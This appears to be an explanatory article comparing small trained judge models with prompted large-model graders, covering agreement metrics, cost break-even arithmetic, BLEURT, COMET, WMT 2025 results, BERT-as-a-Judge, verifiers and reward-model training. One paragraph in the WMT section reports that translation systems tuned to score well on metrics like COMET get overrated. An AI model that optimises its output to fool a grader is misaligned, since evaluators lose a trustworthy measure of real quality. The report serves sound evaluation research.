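# Small Specialised Judge Models as Alternatives to a General-Purpose AI Grader

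## What a small specialised judge is and why people train one

A judge model is an AI model that grades another AI model's output, such as an answer, a summary or a translation. It returns a score, a label or a choice between candidates. In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trace automatic grading back to earlier metrics that counted the words a machine's text shared with a human one. Those metrics work poorly on open-ended questions, where two good answers may have few words in common, so many researchers now use a large language model as the grader instead.

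Suppose a retailer wants to grade all 100,000 answers its chatbot has given customers. At a minute per answer, a person would need more than 1,600 hours. The quick alternative is a general-purpose judge, a large model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which is given written instructions on what to judge and how but isn't trained for the task. The retailer could instead use a specialised judge, a smaller model that it trains on examples of good grading and uses only for grading.

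Small models have anywhere from a few hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to several billion or more. Size and specialisation are separate properties. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained to judge. The best, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, gave the right verdict on 89.55% of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems when the prompt included the correct answer. The retailer could therefore use an existing small model as it is, and training a judge is useful only if the result also outperforms that model.

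A judge can be narrow in its criterion, scoring scheme or data. A model that checks only whether a source supports its summary has a narrow criterion. One that can only choose the better of two texts has a narrow scoring scheme, whatever the texts are about. One trained on a single hospital's discharge notes has narrow data, even if it grades them for a dozen qualities. A judge can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) contrasts evaluation metrics, which tend to measure one quality, with reward models, the judges that supply a training signal for chatbots and therefore have to score all sorts of tasks. The usual reward model is broad in criterion and data but narrow in scoring scheme, because it returns only one number for each answer.

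### Four ways to grade one answer

Li, Jiang and colleagues call a judgment pointwise if the judge receives one candidate answer, pairwise if it receives two, and listwise if it receives more. In each case, the judge may also receive a reference, which is an answer known or assumed to be good. Pointwise and pairwise judging, each with or without a reference, make four arrangements, and the same answer can be judged under all four.

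A customer asks, "How long do I have to return these shoes?" The chatbot replies, "You have 30 days, but you will need the original receipt." The shop's policy allows 30 days from delivery and requires no receipt for online orders.

In pointwise judging without a reference, the judge has only the question and the reply. It might score the reply 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, since the reply is clear and direct and nothing in the text shows the mistake about the receipt. If the judge is also given the policy as a reference, the judgment is still pointwise but is now reference-based. The judge can see that the reply doesn't match the policy, so it should lower the score to 2 or change the label to "incorrect".

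In pairwise judging, the judge compares the original reply with a second one, such as "Returns are open for 30 days after delivery." Without a reference, the judge may well prefer the original because the detail about the receipt makes it look more complete. Given the policy as a reference, the judge should prefer the second reply.

Judging against reference answers requires someone to write them. Pairwise judging requires more judgments than pointwise scoring. Comparing ten versions of the chatbot on one question takes ten pointwise scores, or 45 comparisons if every version is compared with every other. Some judges also favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so careful users run each pair in both orders, which brings the total to 90.

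### Training the judge

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples of one task. For a judge, each example pairs an input (a question and an answer, perhaps with a reference) with the verdict the model should return. The verdicts come from people or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's verdicts is called distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the smaller one as the student.

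*How2Everything* (2026) trained a small judge to detect whether step-by-step instructions written by language models contained a failure. It fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5. On a separate set of examples with human labels, the small judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of the human raters 80.5% of the time. Agreement with the model that supplied the training verdicts therefore makes a distilled judge look better than agreement with human raters does, and the human figure is the more useful one.

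A small judge may be built on an encoder or a text generator. An encoder reads the whole text at once and converts it into a list of numbers, from which a small added layer computes a score or a probability for each label, without writing any text. A text generator produces its verdict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can write out reasons first. Writing out reasons takes more time and money, and the benefit varies. Of the 13 small judges that Laddha and colleagues could test with both a 10-token and an 8,192-token limit, 8 were more accurate on mathematics with the shorter limit, and 8 were more accurate on general reasoning with the longer one.

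### Measuring a judge

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a human label or a known correct answer. Accuracy means little without the chance level. Guessing at random which of two answers is better gets 50% on average. If nine in ten of the retailer's answers are good, a judge that calls every answer good scores 90% but misses every bad one.

When a judge gives scores, researchers often report its correlation with human scores, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relation. Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of scores, and Kendall's compares the number of answer pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. A judge that gives every answer exactly one point less than the human raters has a perfect correlation on all three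 measures but never gives the same score as they do. This constant difference is harmless when choosing the better of two chatbots, but not when deciding which answers fall below a pass mark.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned labels independently, each at their usual rate. Suppose a judge and a human agree on 80% of answers, and each calls 70% of them good. By chance, both would say "good" on 49% of answers and "bad" on 9%, so p_e is 0.58 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

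The correction for chance agreement can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 general-purpose judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert human votes, and found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement on two equally likely choices would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining difference may arise because the human votes include ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

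Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of items but had a kappa of only 0.067, because almost everything they looked at was correct and chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. A low kappa on such data is therefore weak evidence against a judge, and it helps to have the raw agreement rate and the share of each label alongside it.

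These numbers need to be compared with how much people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human raters who compared answers with a known correct one reached a kappa of 0.801 with each other, so a judge that scores 0.79 on that task agrees with the humans about as well as they agree among themselves. People agree less on harder tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical benchmark on which clinicians' scores had an intraclass correlation (a measure of consistency between raters) of 0.43, while a panel of AI judges reached 0.47. A judge's measured agreement also depends on which human standard is used. In one study reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on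 51%.

### The case for a narrow judge, and against

The most obvious reason to train a small judge is the running cost. *SAGE* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge of search relevance that makes tens of millions of gradings a day. It was distilled from a larger judge built on OpenAI's o3. The o3 judge costs 92 times as much per grading, and a human costs at least 154 times as much. Grading can also cost more than the work being graded. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they checked. Small models also tend to be faster, especially those that write no text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), one such model had a median response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6.

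Another reason to train a small judge is to have control over it. Laddha and colleagues point out that using a hosted model sends data outside the local network. This can rule out a hosted model for a hospital, which may not have permission to send patient records to an outside service. They also note that the provider can change versions silently, so that last month's scores and this month's come from different judges. Even within one version, verdicts can vary. A prompted judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

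Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability but whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. The win rate of the answer in a given position differed from 50% by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. Privacy and fixed weights are reasons to run a model on one's own machines rather than to train a judge, since an open model offers both without that training.

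Training fits a judge more closely to the criterion. Gehrmann asked several large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether summaries were supported by their source articles, using the same instructions given to human raters. The best model reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human labels, while an older model fine-tuned on labels from the same collection reached 0.59. The human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so part of that lead may come from the raters' habits, which only the fine-tuned model had the chance to learn. Learning those habits is an advantage if the raters set the standard, but not if they were careless.

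Gehrmann's other comparison had a more mixed result. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two translations more often than GPT-4o did when the translation was into German (68% against 61%) or Chinese (86% against 80%). It did much worse than GPT-4o when the translation was into English, both from German (59% against 71%) and from Chinese (59% against 77%). It is striking that a model of this size beat GPT-4o at all on a hard test set, but a buyer who had seen results for only one direction of translation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

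However, a specialised judge takes more work. Someone has to collect labelled examples, including enough of the rare bad answers for the model to learn from. If the retailer changes its returns policy or decides that tone matters too, a general-purpose judge needs a new sentence in its prompt, while a specialised one may need new labels and another round of training. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend independently validating any fine-tuned medical judge on held-out clinical data and rechecking its performance and biases after every retraining. Fine-tuned judges are also less flexible, and *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) advises against using them outside their speciality.

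### When the training cost comes back

Laddha and colleagues write the cost of a prompted judge in a form that amounts to:

total cost = N × (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens)

N is the number of judgments, and the prices are per token. In a hypothetical case for the retailer, the prompt, including instructions, question and answer, has 1,500 tokens and costs $0.003 at $2 per million. The verdict and a short explanation have 300 tokens and cost another $0.003 at $10 per million. Each judgment therefore costs $0.006, and all 100,000 cost $600.

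Suppose a specialised judge costs $5,000 to train, including labels, computing and staff time. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that judging 1,000 questions cost $0.10 with a 27-billion-parameter open model on the team's own hardware, $0.40 with GPT-4o-mini and $30 with Claude Opus. If the specialised judge costs as little to run as the open model, the retailer saves $0.0059 of the $0.006 that each judgment would otherwise cost. It then breaks even after about 847,000 judgments, which is more than eight batches of the present size, so for a single batch it should write a prompt instead of training a judge.

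The answer depends heavily on the price of the judge that the small one replaces. The table keeps the $5,000 and $0.10 figures fixed and varies the rest. The GPT-5 price, about $15 for 7,000 examples, comes from *How2Everything*.

| Judge to be replaced | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Judgments needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | $30.00 | 167,000 |
| The hypothetical judge above | $6.00 | 847,000 |
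| The same, with 70% of input tokens at a 90% discount | $4.11 | 1.25 million |
| The same, at full price, with a 10-token verdict | $3.10 | 1.67 million |
| GPT-5 | $2.14 | 2.45 million |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.40 | 16.7 million |

The discount in the third row is real. In *Making evaluations cost-efficient* (October 2026), Microsoft explained that the large providers charge 50 to 90% less for input that repeats the opening of an earlier prompt. Microsoft also reported that moving the unchanging instructions to the top of its judge prompts had raised the cached share of its agent-evaluation traffic from under 1% to roughly 70%. Cutting the explanation saves so much because output tokens list at four to six times the price of input tokens.

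The training cost can vary just as much. At the GPT-5 price above, the 73,000 labels behind the *How2Everything* judge would have cost about $160. Most of a $5,000 budget would pay for human labels, checks and the engineer's time. A team that could do all of this for $500 would break even at about 85,000 judgments, so the retailer's single batch would be just large enough to recover the cost.

### How much people use them

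Some organisations grade so much that training a judge clearly saves money. Ten million judgments a day, the low end of what *SAGE* describes, would cost $60,000 at the retailer's hypothetical price, so a $5,000 outlay would be recovered in about two hours. Microsoft reports that the evaluation service of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, makes hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day, roughly a dozen per batch run, and uses billions of prompt tokens every two weeks. Those calls are spread across many criteria, so any single criterion may not approach the break-even point quickly. The first three savings that Microsoft describes all make the prompted judge cheaper. One of them, scoring five or six rubrics in a single call, cuts input tokens by 61 to 71%.

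In published research, specialised judges are a small minority. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies and found that 43 used judges without medical specialisation. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies, 27 of which used no other model family. The figure of 43 only approximates the number of studies with untrained judges, since 11 of the 49 report supervised fine-tuning and some of the six "specialised" ones just told a general model to act as an expert. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed a larger set of 134 healthcare studies, of which 132 used prompt engineering, 10 fine-tuning and 5 distillation. Outside medicine, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) counts 33 papers that use a language model to evaluate multilingual output. Seven used a judge fine-tuned or specialised for evaluation, and 26 used a GPT model.

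These are counts of research papers, and companies that grade millions of answers may behave differently. But the pattern makes sense, because a study that grades a few thousand answers once will rarely recover the cost of training a judge. Researchers who train one anyway tend to have another motive. Besides lower running costs, Li, Li and colleagues cite reproducibility and the need to keep patient data on the premises. They add that the trade-off with fine-tuned judges is some loss of agreement with the strongest general models.

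## Judges that compare an answer with a reference

Two of the older metrics that count shared words, BLEU and ROUGE, remain common. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, also lowers the score when the answer omits words from the reference.

Suppose the retailer's reference answer is "You can return the shoes within 30 days of delivery." One chatbot replies, "Send them back no later than thirty days after they arrive." This is correct but shares only the word "days" with the reference. Its single-word ROUGE score is 0.10 out of 1, and its BLEU score is 0 because no two consecutive words match. Another chatbot replies, "You can return the shoes within 90 days of delivery." This is wrong, but nine of its ten words match, so it scores 0.90 on ROUGE and 0.66 on BLEU.

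### BLEURT: learning the human rating

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained an encoder to predict how a person would rate a sentence, given a reference. They started from BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. The reference and the candidate sentence go into BERT together, and BERT returns a list of numbers, v, that represents the pair. A linear layer then computes the rating as a weighted sum:

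rating = W · v + b

W holds one weight for each number in v, and b is a constant. Training adjusts W, b and BERT's parameters to reduce the squared difference between this rating and the human rating.

Human ratings are scarce. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, had only 5,360 rated translations in its training data for 2017. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained their judge in three stages. The first is BERT's ordinary training, in which it learns to fill gaps in a large body of text. The second uses unrated synthetic sentence pairs, and the third uses the human ratings.

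For the synthetic stage, they made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia text. Some came from masking words and having BERT fill the gaps, which gives a fluent sentence that may mean something else. Others came from translating the sentence into another language and back, which usually keeps the meaning but changes the wording. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the results to imitate systems that cut a sentence short.

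Software then computed nine training signals for each pair:

- BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, a measure that compares words by their vectors, so that "buy" can partly match "purchase"
- four estimates of how likely one sentence is to be a round-trip translation of the other, through French or German and in either direction
- the probabilities that the original sentence implies the altered one, contradicts it or does neither
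- a label for whether the alteration came from round-trip translation

BLEURT learned to predict all nine before it received any human ratings. On the WMT 2017 test, which covered translations from seven languages into English, its average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 62.5 out of a perfect 100. Sentence-level BLEU scored 32.4, and BLEURT without the synthetic stage scored 59.8. Ignoring ties, BLEURT therefore ordered about 81% of translation pairs the same way as the human raters, compared with 66% for BLEU and 80% for BLEURT without the synthetic stage.

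So most of the improvement over BLEU came from fine-tuning BERT on a few thousand human ratings. The synthetic stage helped a smaller version of BLEURT more, raising its score from 56.8 to 61.0. It helped less in later years, when there were more human ratings, adding 1.1 points in 2018 and 0.6 in 2019. The synthetic stage also made BLEURT much more robust when the test translations were better than those in its training data.

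When Sellam and colleagues tried the signals separately, BERTScore, the implication probabilities and the round-trip estimates improved the final judge, while BLEU and ROUGE made it worse. They kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway, because these might agree better with people on some future task.

### COMET, and doing without the reference

The original BLEURT works only for English. COMET, a later family of translation metrics, covers many languages and also takes the source text as input. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 version, COMET-22, as an encoder that represents the source, the translation and the reference as vectors and computes a score from them. Its developers fine-tuned it on human ratings from WMT 2017 to 2019 and one other collection.

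CometKiwi, its sister model, is trained on the same data but scores the translation against the source, without a reference. This makes it useful for new text that nobody has translated yet. The task is also harder, because the model has to infer from the source what a good translation would contain.

CometKiwi, a metric with 550 million parameters, beat GPT-4o on translations into German and Chinese and lost to it on translations into English. Gehrmann ran that test on the hard part of the RewardBench-M benchmark, where human raters had given similar scores to the two translations being compared. Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters, almost tied with CometKiwi on translations into German (69% against 68%) and did worse on translations into Chinese (79% against 86%). It did better on translations into English, where CometKiwi was not far above chance.

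### Trained metrics and large models at WMT

WMT provides a much broader comparison. Its 2025 evaluation task covered 16 language pairs, 14 of them with references, and about 20 translation systems for each pair. The organisers chose source texts that are hard to translate. They tested whether each judge could identify the better of two translation systems overall (the system level) and the better of two translations of the same passage (the segment level).

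The table shows average agreement with the human scores on the 14 language pairs with references, where 1 is perfect agreement. MetricX-25 is a trained 12-billion-parameter metric from Google, and TASER is a prompted judge that uses OpenAI's o3. YiSi-1 compares word vectors, much as BERTScore does, and chrF counts shared runs of characters.

| Judge | Kind | Reference | System level | Segment level |
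|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER | prompted | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | prompted | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | prompted | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | vector similarity | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character overlap | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | word overlap | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | trained | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | trained | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
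| MetricX-25 | trained | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi | trained | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Prompted large models beat the trained metrics at the system level, and even BLEU beat them at both levels. This is surprising because trained metrics had done well in recent years. Lavie and colleagues say they can't fully explain it, but they point to the difficult sources, the longer passages and the wider range of languages.

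The organisers found one partial cause. Some developers tune their translation systems to score well on metrics such as COMET, and those metrics then overrate the translations. When the organisers kept only translation systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25 without references. GPT-4.1's agreement hardly changed, at 0.840, and remained well above both.

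The segment-level results are harder to interpret. The organisers included a control model that receives only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it can't measure accuracy. It still scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi, which makes the segment-level ranking a poor basis for choosing a judge.

The effect of the reference is clearer, because two of the judges were entered both with and without one. Adding the reference raised TASER's segment-level score from 0.499 to 0.549 and MetricX-25's from 0.524 to 0.539, and both also improved at the system level. TASER uses o3, so references still help even a very capable model.

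Trained metrics also missed some very bad translations. Several systems translated English into Serbian in the wrong script, and human raters scored such output close to zero. The organisers measured how well each judge identified these very bad translations using the F1 score, which falls when a judge misses bad translations or flags acceptable ones. For Serbian, COMET-22 scored 42% and CometKiwi 55%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human rater.

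The 2026 results look better for small judges. The findings paper, listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". But a compact open model can be trained as a judge or just prompted to act as one, so the subtitle doesn't show whether the training is worthwhile.

Some 2026 entrants did not train a model. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prompted GPT-5.4 to score each translation without listing errors or giving reasons. They wrote and refined various prompts, and kept only those that separated good translations from bad ones better than CometKiwi and a related trained metric did. Scoring the whole 2026 test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. They tested their prompts mainly on translations into Chinese and German, and leave open whether the approach can match fine-tuning.

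### From similarity to correctness

A translation can be slightly better or worse, but many answers, such as how many days a customer has to return shoes, are either right or wrong. For these, the judge has to decide whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, rather than measure how similar the two texts are.

Bulian and colleagues defined this task in *Tomayto, Tomahto* (2022). An answer counts as equivalent if, for the question asked, it is at least as good as the reference. Swapping the answer and the reference can therefore change the result. The answer "8 May 1945" passes if the reference is "May 1945", because it adds correct detail, but "May 1945" may be too vague if the reference is "8 May 1945". The researchers collected more than 23,000 human judgments on answers to SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a given passage, and fine-tuned BERT on them.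 The resulting judge, BEM, matched the human judgments better than word overlap did.

*PEDANTS* (2024) uses an even simpler judge, a small statistical classifier that works from word features, the type of question, and rules from trivia competitions for accepting answers. It needs almost no compute to run, and its developers found it more stable than exact matching or BERTScore.

Both judges date from when most answers were short. Current language models often write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer, so the judge has to find the answer as well as check it. Benchmark software usually prompts the model to end with "Final answer:" and then searches for that phrase. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how often this method fails, using answers from 36 open models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks.

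Sometimes the search finds no answer. The largest Llama 3 model ignored the format in over 60% of its answers to open mathematics questions, and its measured accuracy was 30 points too low. Other times, the search finds the answer but fails to match it to the reference. The largest Qwen 3 model followed the format on nearly all multiple-choice questions but still lost 24 points, and fell by an average of 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models. Errors of this size make a leaderboard nearly useless for comparing models of similar ability.

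### How BERT-as-a-Judge works

The proposed replacement is EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the model's full answer and the reference, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. An answer counts as correct if that probability is above 0.5.

The training labels come from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a much larger model from Nvidia. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave it the same question, answer and reference, and asked it whether the final answer meant the same as the reference, ignoring any reasoning that came before. They labelled about a million triplets this way. Training took about 20 hours of GPU time.

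The triplets came from seven of the 15 tasks, and the other eight tested the judge on unfamiliar material. Both sets include multiple-choice questions, questions about a given passage, and open mathematics problems. The table averages the published accuracies separately for the seven training tasks and the eight unfamiliar ones. Apart from the fine-tuned Qwen 3, the language models received only a prompt, and they gave their verdicts without writing out reasoning.

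| Judge | Parameters | Seven training tasks | Eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and match | none | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3, prompted | 0.6 billion | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 3, fine-tuned | 0.6 billion | 93.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen 3, prompted | 14 billion | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 12 billion | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 0.21 billion | 95.7% | 92.8% |

On average, the encoder beat prompted models about 60 times its size on the training tasks, but on other tasks it scored slightly below Gemma 3 and level with Qwen 3. The differences were larger on some individual tasks. On SQuAD-v2, a passage task in the training set, the encoder scored 89.3% and both large models scored 81.1%. On DROP, a passage task outside the training set, the encoder scored 88.2% and Gemma 3 scored 92.5%. Part of the encoder's advantage therefore comes from learning the conventions of particular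 tasks, but it still performs very well on new tasks for a model that takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor.

On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems among the hardest mathematics tasks, about 85% of the models' answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would be about 85% accurate. The encoder was 92.5% accurate, making roughly half as many errors as such a judge. Searching and matching was almost as accurate as the encoder, at 91.6%, probably because the answers are whole numbers.

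Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also retrained the encoder without the answers of certain models, then tested it on those answers. The 12 excluded models came from four families. The largest drop was 3 points, for a small model's answers about passages, and most changes were below 1 point. This is good evidence that the judge's performance doesn't depend on having been trained on a particular model's style, at least among open models from the same period.

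### What the encoder needs

Removing the question from the judge's input lowered its accuracy on passage questions from 89.2% to 84.2%, but its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 93.9%. In mathematics, the judge mostly needs to check whether two expressions are equal. For a passage question, it may need the context to tell whether two different phrases refer to the same thing.

The format of the training answers matters too. An encoder trained only on answers ending in "Final answer:" scored 84.3% on free-form answers about passages, while one trained on free-form answers scored 91.6%. A team whose chatbot writes free-form answers should therefore train its judge on similar answers.

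The encoder needs little data to reach most of this performance. With 100,000 triplets and two hours of GPU time, it did about as well on multiple-choice and mathematics tasks as it did with a million triplets. Only the passage tasks clearly benefited from more. Using the encoder only when the search for "Final answer:" finds nothing saves money but works less well. On passage tasks, this raised accuracy from 73.0% to only 75.2%, far below the encoder's 89.2% when used alone, because most errors on those tasks come from matching the answer after the search has found it.

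### Why BLEURT scored 38%

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested BLEURT, which gave the right verdict on only 38% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They don't explain this result, but BLEURT may have marked every answer as wrong. The models answered 62% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a judge that did this would score 38%. The same pattern appears on other tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the models answered 84.9% correctly and BLEURT scored 15.1%.

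BLEURT therefore seems to have marked nearly everything as wrong, which makes sense given its training. It learned to rate how well one sentence conveys the content of another, but here it had to compare a long piece of reasoning with a reference that might be a single letter. Those two texts differ even when the answer is correct, so the rating rarely passes the cut-off of 0.5. A different cut-off might have given a better result, so the 38% is weak evidence of how well BLEURT could rank these answers. It does show that a good similarity judge can fail as a correctness judge if nobody adapts it.

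### Who labelled the test

The accuracies above measure agreement with Nemotron, which also labelled the training data, so they may overstate the encoder's accuracy, as agreement with GPT-5 did for the *How2Everything* judge. To check the labels, 11 people made 3,212 judgments on a sample of the answers, and they agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time. Of the 80 disagreements, a third involved answers that one could reasonably mark either way, and about a fifth were reading errors by the human raters.

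The paper gives a formula for converting agreement with Nemotron into agreement with people:

A_H = (2ρ − 1) × A_S + (1 − ρ)

A_S is the judge's agreement with Nemotron, ρ is Nemotron's agreement with people, and A_H is the judge's estimated agreement with people. If ρ is 97.5%, the encoder's A_S of 98.5% on MMLU gives an A_H of about 96.1%. The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to agree with Nemotron whether Nemotron is right or wrong, which is doubtful for a judge that learned from Nemotron. But even if the encoder repeated all of Nemotron's mistakes, its agreement with people would be 96.0%.

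The shared labels therefore hardly affect the conclusion that the encoder is accurate. They matter more when comparing it with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, which were not trained on Nemotron's labels. Human labels could change any judge's accuracy by up to 2.5 points in either direction. That is more than the encoder's average lead of 1.3 points over Gemma 3 on the training tasks, so it is safer to call the three judges about equally good.

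### Small models that write their verdict

A small text generator can do the same job. Fine-tuning the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on the same data raised its accuracy on the seven training tasks from 59.6% to 93.5%. It still did worse than the encoder, which has a third as many parameters, and the difference was larger on the eight other tasks. However, both models were trained with the same amount of compute, so the larger generator got fewer training steps. With more training, it might have caught up.

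Training on general judging doesn't seem to be enough. JudgeLM, a family of models trained to grade chatbot answers from 1 to 10, did poorly in the same test. Its 33-billion-parameter version gave the right verdict on 66.6% of MMLU answers and 44.3% of answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted any score above 5 as "correct", which may have lowered JudgeLM's results, but the larger model was clearly no substitute for a small one trained for this task.

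Other researchers have trained text generators specifically to match final answers to references. These models are often called verifiers. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained xVerify models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on many language models' responses to questions with checkable answers. All versions exceeded 95% accuracy on both the ordinary test set and a separate set meant to test generalisation. The smallest did better than every other method in the comparison except GPT-4o, and a 3-billion-parameter version also beat GPT-4o.

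CompassVerifier, from Liu and colleagues (2025), comes in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. It handles answers with several parts, formulas and sequences, and it has a third label, "invalid", for responses that are cut off, repetitive or otherwise unusable. This label helps developers distinguish a response that stops halfway from a wrong answer. CompassVerifier outperformed general-purpose models and earlier verifiers on VerifierBench, but the same team built that benchmark, so, as with xVerify, the results may somewhat overstate its performance.

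For questions with checkable answers, a model of a few hundred million to a few billion parameters can replace a much larger judge with little or no loss. The evidence is stronger here than for translation, where large models outperformed the trained metrics in 2025. The likely reason is that checking a final answer against a reference requires far less knowledge than judging a translation.

### When the reference is wrong, missing or too narrow

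All of these judges depend on the reference being correct. If the retailer extends its return period to 60 days and forgets to update the reference, the judge will reject correct answers and accept outdated ones. A more capable judge may not notice the error either. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told Nemotron to use only the information it was given, so an error in the reference carries over into the labels and then into the encoder trained on them.

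WMT 2025 shows how much poor references can matter. The human raters also scored the reference translations, without knowing in advance whether they were good. The reference ranked first alone in five language pairs but did badly in three others, including English to Chinese, where it ranked between 11th and 13th of 19. The system-level agreement of BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore was about 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the pairs with poor references than in those with good ones. For COMET-22, which also uses the source text, agreement fell by only 0.04. Several judges that use no reference did better in the pairs with poor references, by up to 0.20, so those pairs were not simply harder to judge.

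Often there is no reference. WMT 2025 had none for translations into Italian and Maasai. WMT (2026) offered references for only some language pairs, and its data format allows references that are machine translations corrected by people or entirely machine-produced. Such references are cheaper, but a judge that relies on them may favour translation systems similar to the one that produced the reference.

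A correct reference can also be too narrow. A customer asks what to do with shoes that don't fit, and the reference says to return them for a refund. A chatbot that suggests exchanging them for another size gives equally good advice but fails the comparison. Using several references can reduce this problem. When Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on descriptions generated from data, they scored each description against every available reference and kept the highest score. But someone has to write each reference, and the method only works if the good answers are few enough to list. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limited their study to English questions with objectively checkable answers and left summaries, translations and computer code to future work. No list of references could cover every good apology to an annoyed customer, so judging apologies requires a judge that doesn't need a reference.

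## Reward models that give each answer a score

A reward model can grade an answer such as an apology without a reference answer, because it has learned from many examples which of two answers people preferred. Developers mainly use its scores to train chatbots, but they can also use them to grade finished answers or pick the best of several drafts.

Most reward models start as text generators. A text generator converts the text so far into a list of numbers, v, and computes from v how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To build a reward model, developers replace that last step with a small layer that computes one number:

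r = w · v

Here v represents the prompt and the whole answer, and w is a list of weights. BLEURT's final layer works in almost the same way, but BLEURT learned from ratings of single sentences, while a reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled to show which answer is better.

Comparing answers in pairs makes it easier to combine the opinions of different raters. One rater may give an apology 4 out of 5 and another may give it 3, even if both agree on which of two apologies is better. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected labels from both people and AI models. They found it impractical to hold all the raters to one scale, so they asked them to choose between two answers.

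### From preferences to scores

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Reward models use exp(r) as the strength, which allows r itself to be any number:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives a simpler form:

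P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and large positive differences give values close to 1. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(other))

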